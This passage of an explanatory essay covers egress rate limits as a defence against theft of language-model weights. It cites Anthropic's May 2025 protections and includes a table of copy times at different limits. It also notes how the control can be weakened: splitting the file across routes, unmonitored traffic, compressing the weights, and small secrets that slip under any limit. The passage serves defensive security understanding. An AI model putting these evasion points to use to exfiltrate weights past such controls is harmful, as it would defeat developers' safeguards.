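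Counting bits is the right approach when the harm comes from moving a large amount of data, as in the theft of a language model's weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them all can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic described limits on the rate at which data can leave its internal systems, and listed them among its protections against theft by non-state attackers. A thief has to send a lot of data to steal the weights, and security systems can detect and block the unusually heavy traffic.

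Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 billion bits a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 million bits a second | 93 days |
| 100,000 bits a second | 2.5 years |

One bit can open a dam and release a whole reservoir because the water is already there. Someone trying to steal a model's weights doesn't already have most of them, so no short signal can replace the file. Limiting how fast data can leave the network therefore works even if the thief is very clever and controls much of that network. Anthropic expected eventually to lower the rate limits until stealing the weights before being detected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

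The limit has to apply to all routes out together and to the total over time, or a thief could split the file and send the pieces slowly. Somebody also has to monitor the traffic, because a 93-day delay helps little if nobody checks for a year. If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size and still have a useful model, all the times in the table would also fall to a quarter.

Under these limits, people with honest reasons to move large files must use approved routes or wait. But to set the limits, Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its systems, and it found that this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

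A traffic limit protects only large pieces of data. The six-digit code for the dam's remote control takes about 20 bits, so a thief could send it 5,000 times a second even at the slowest rate in the table.
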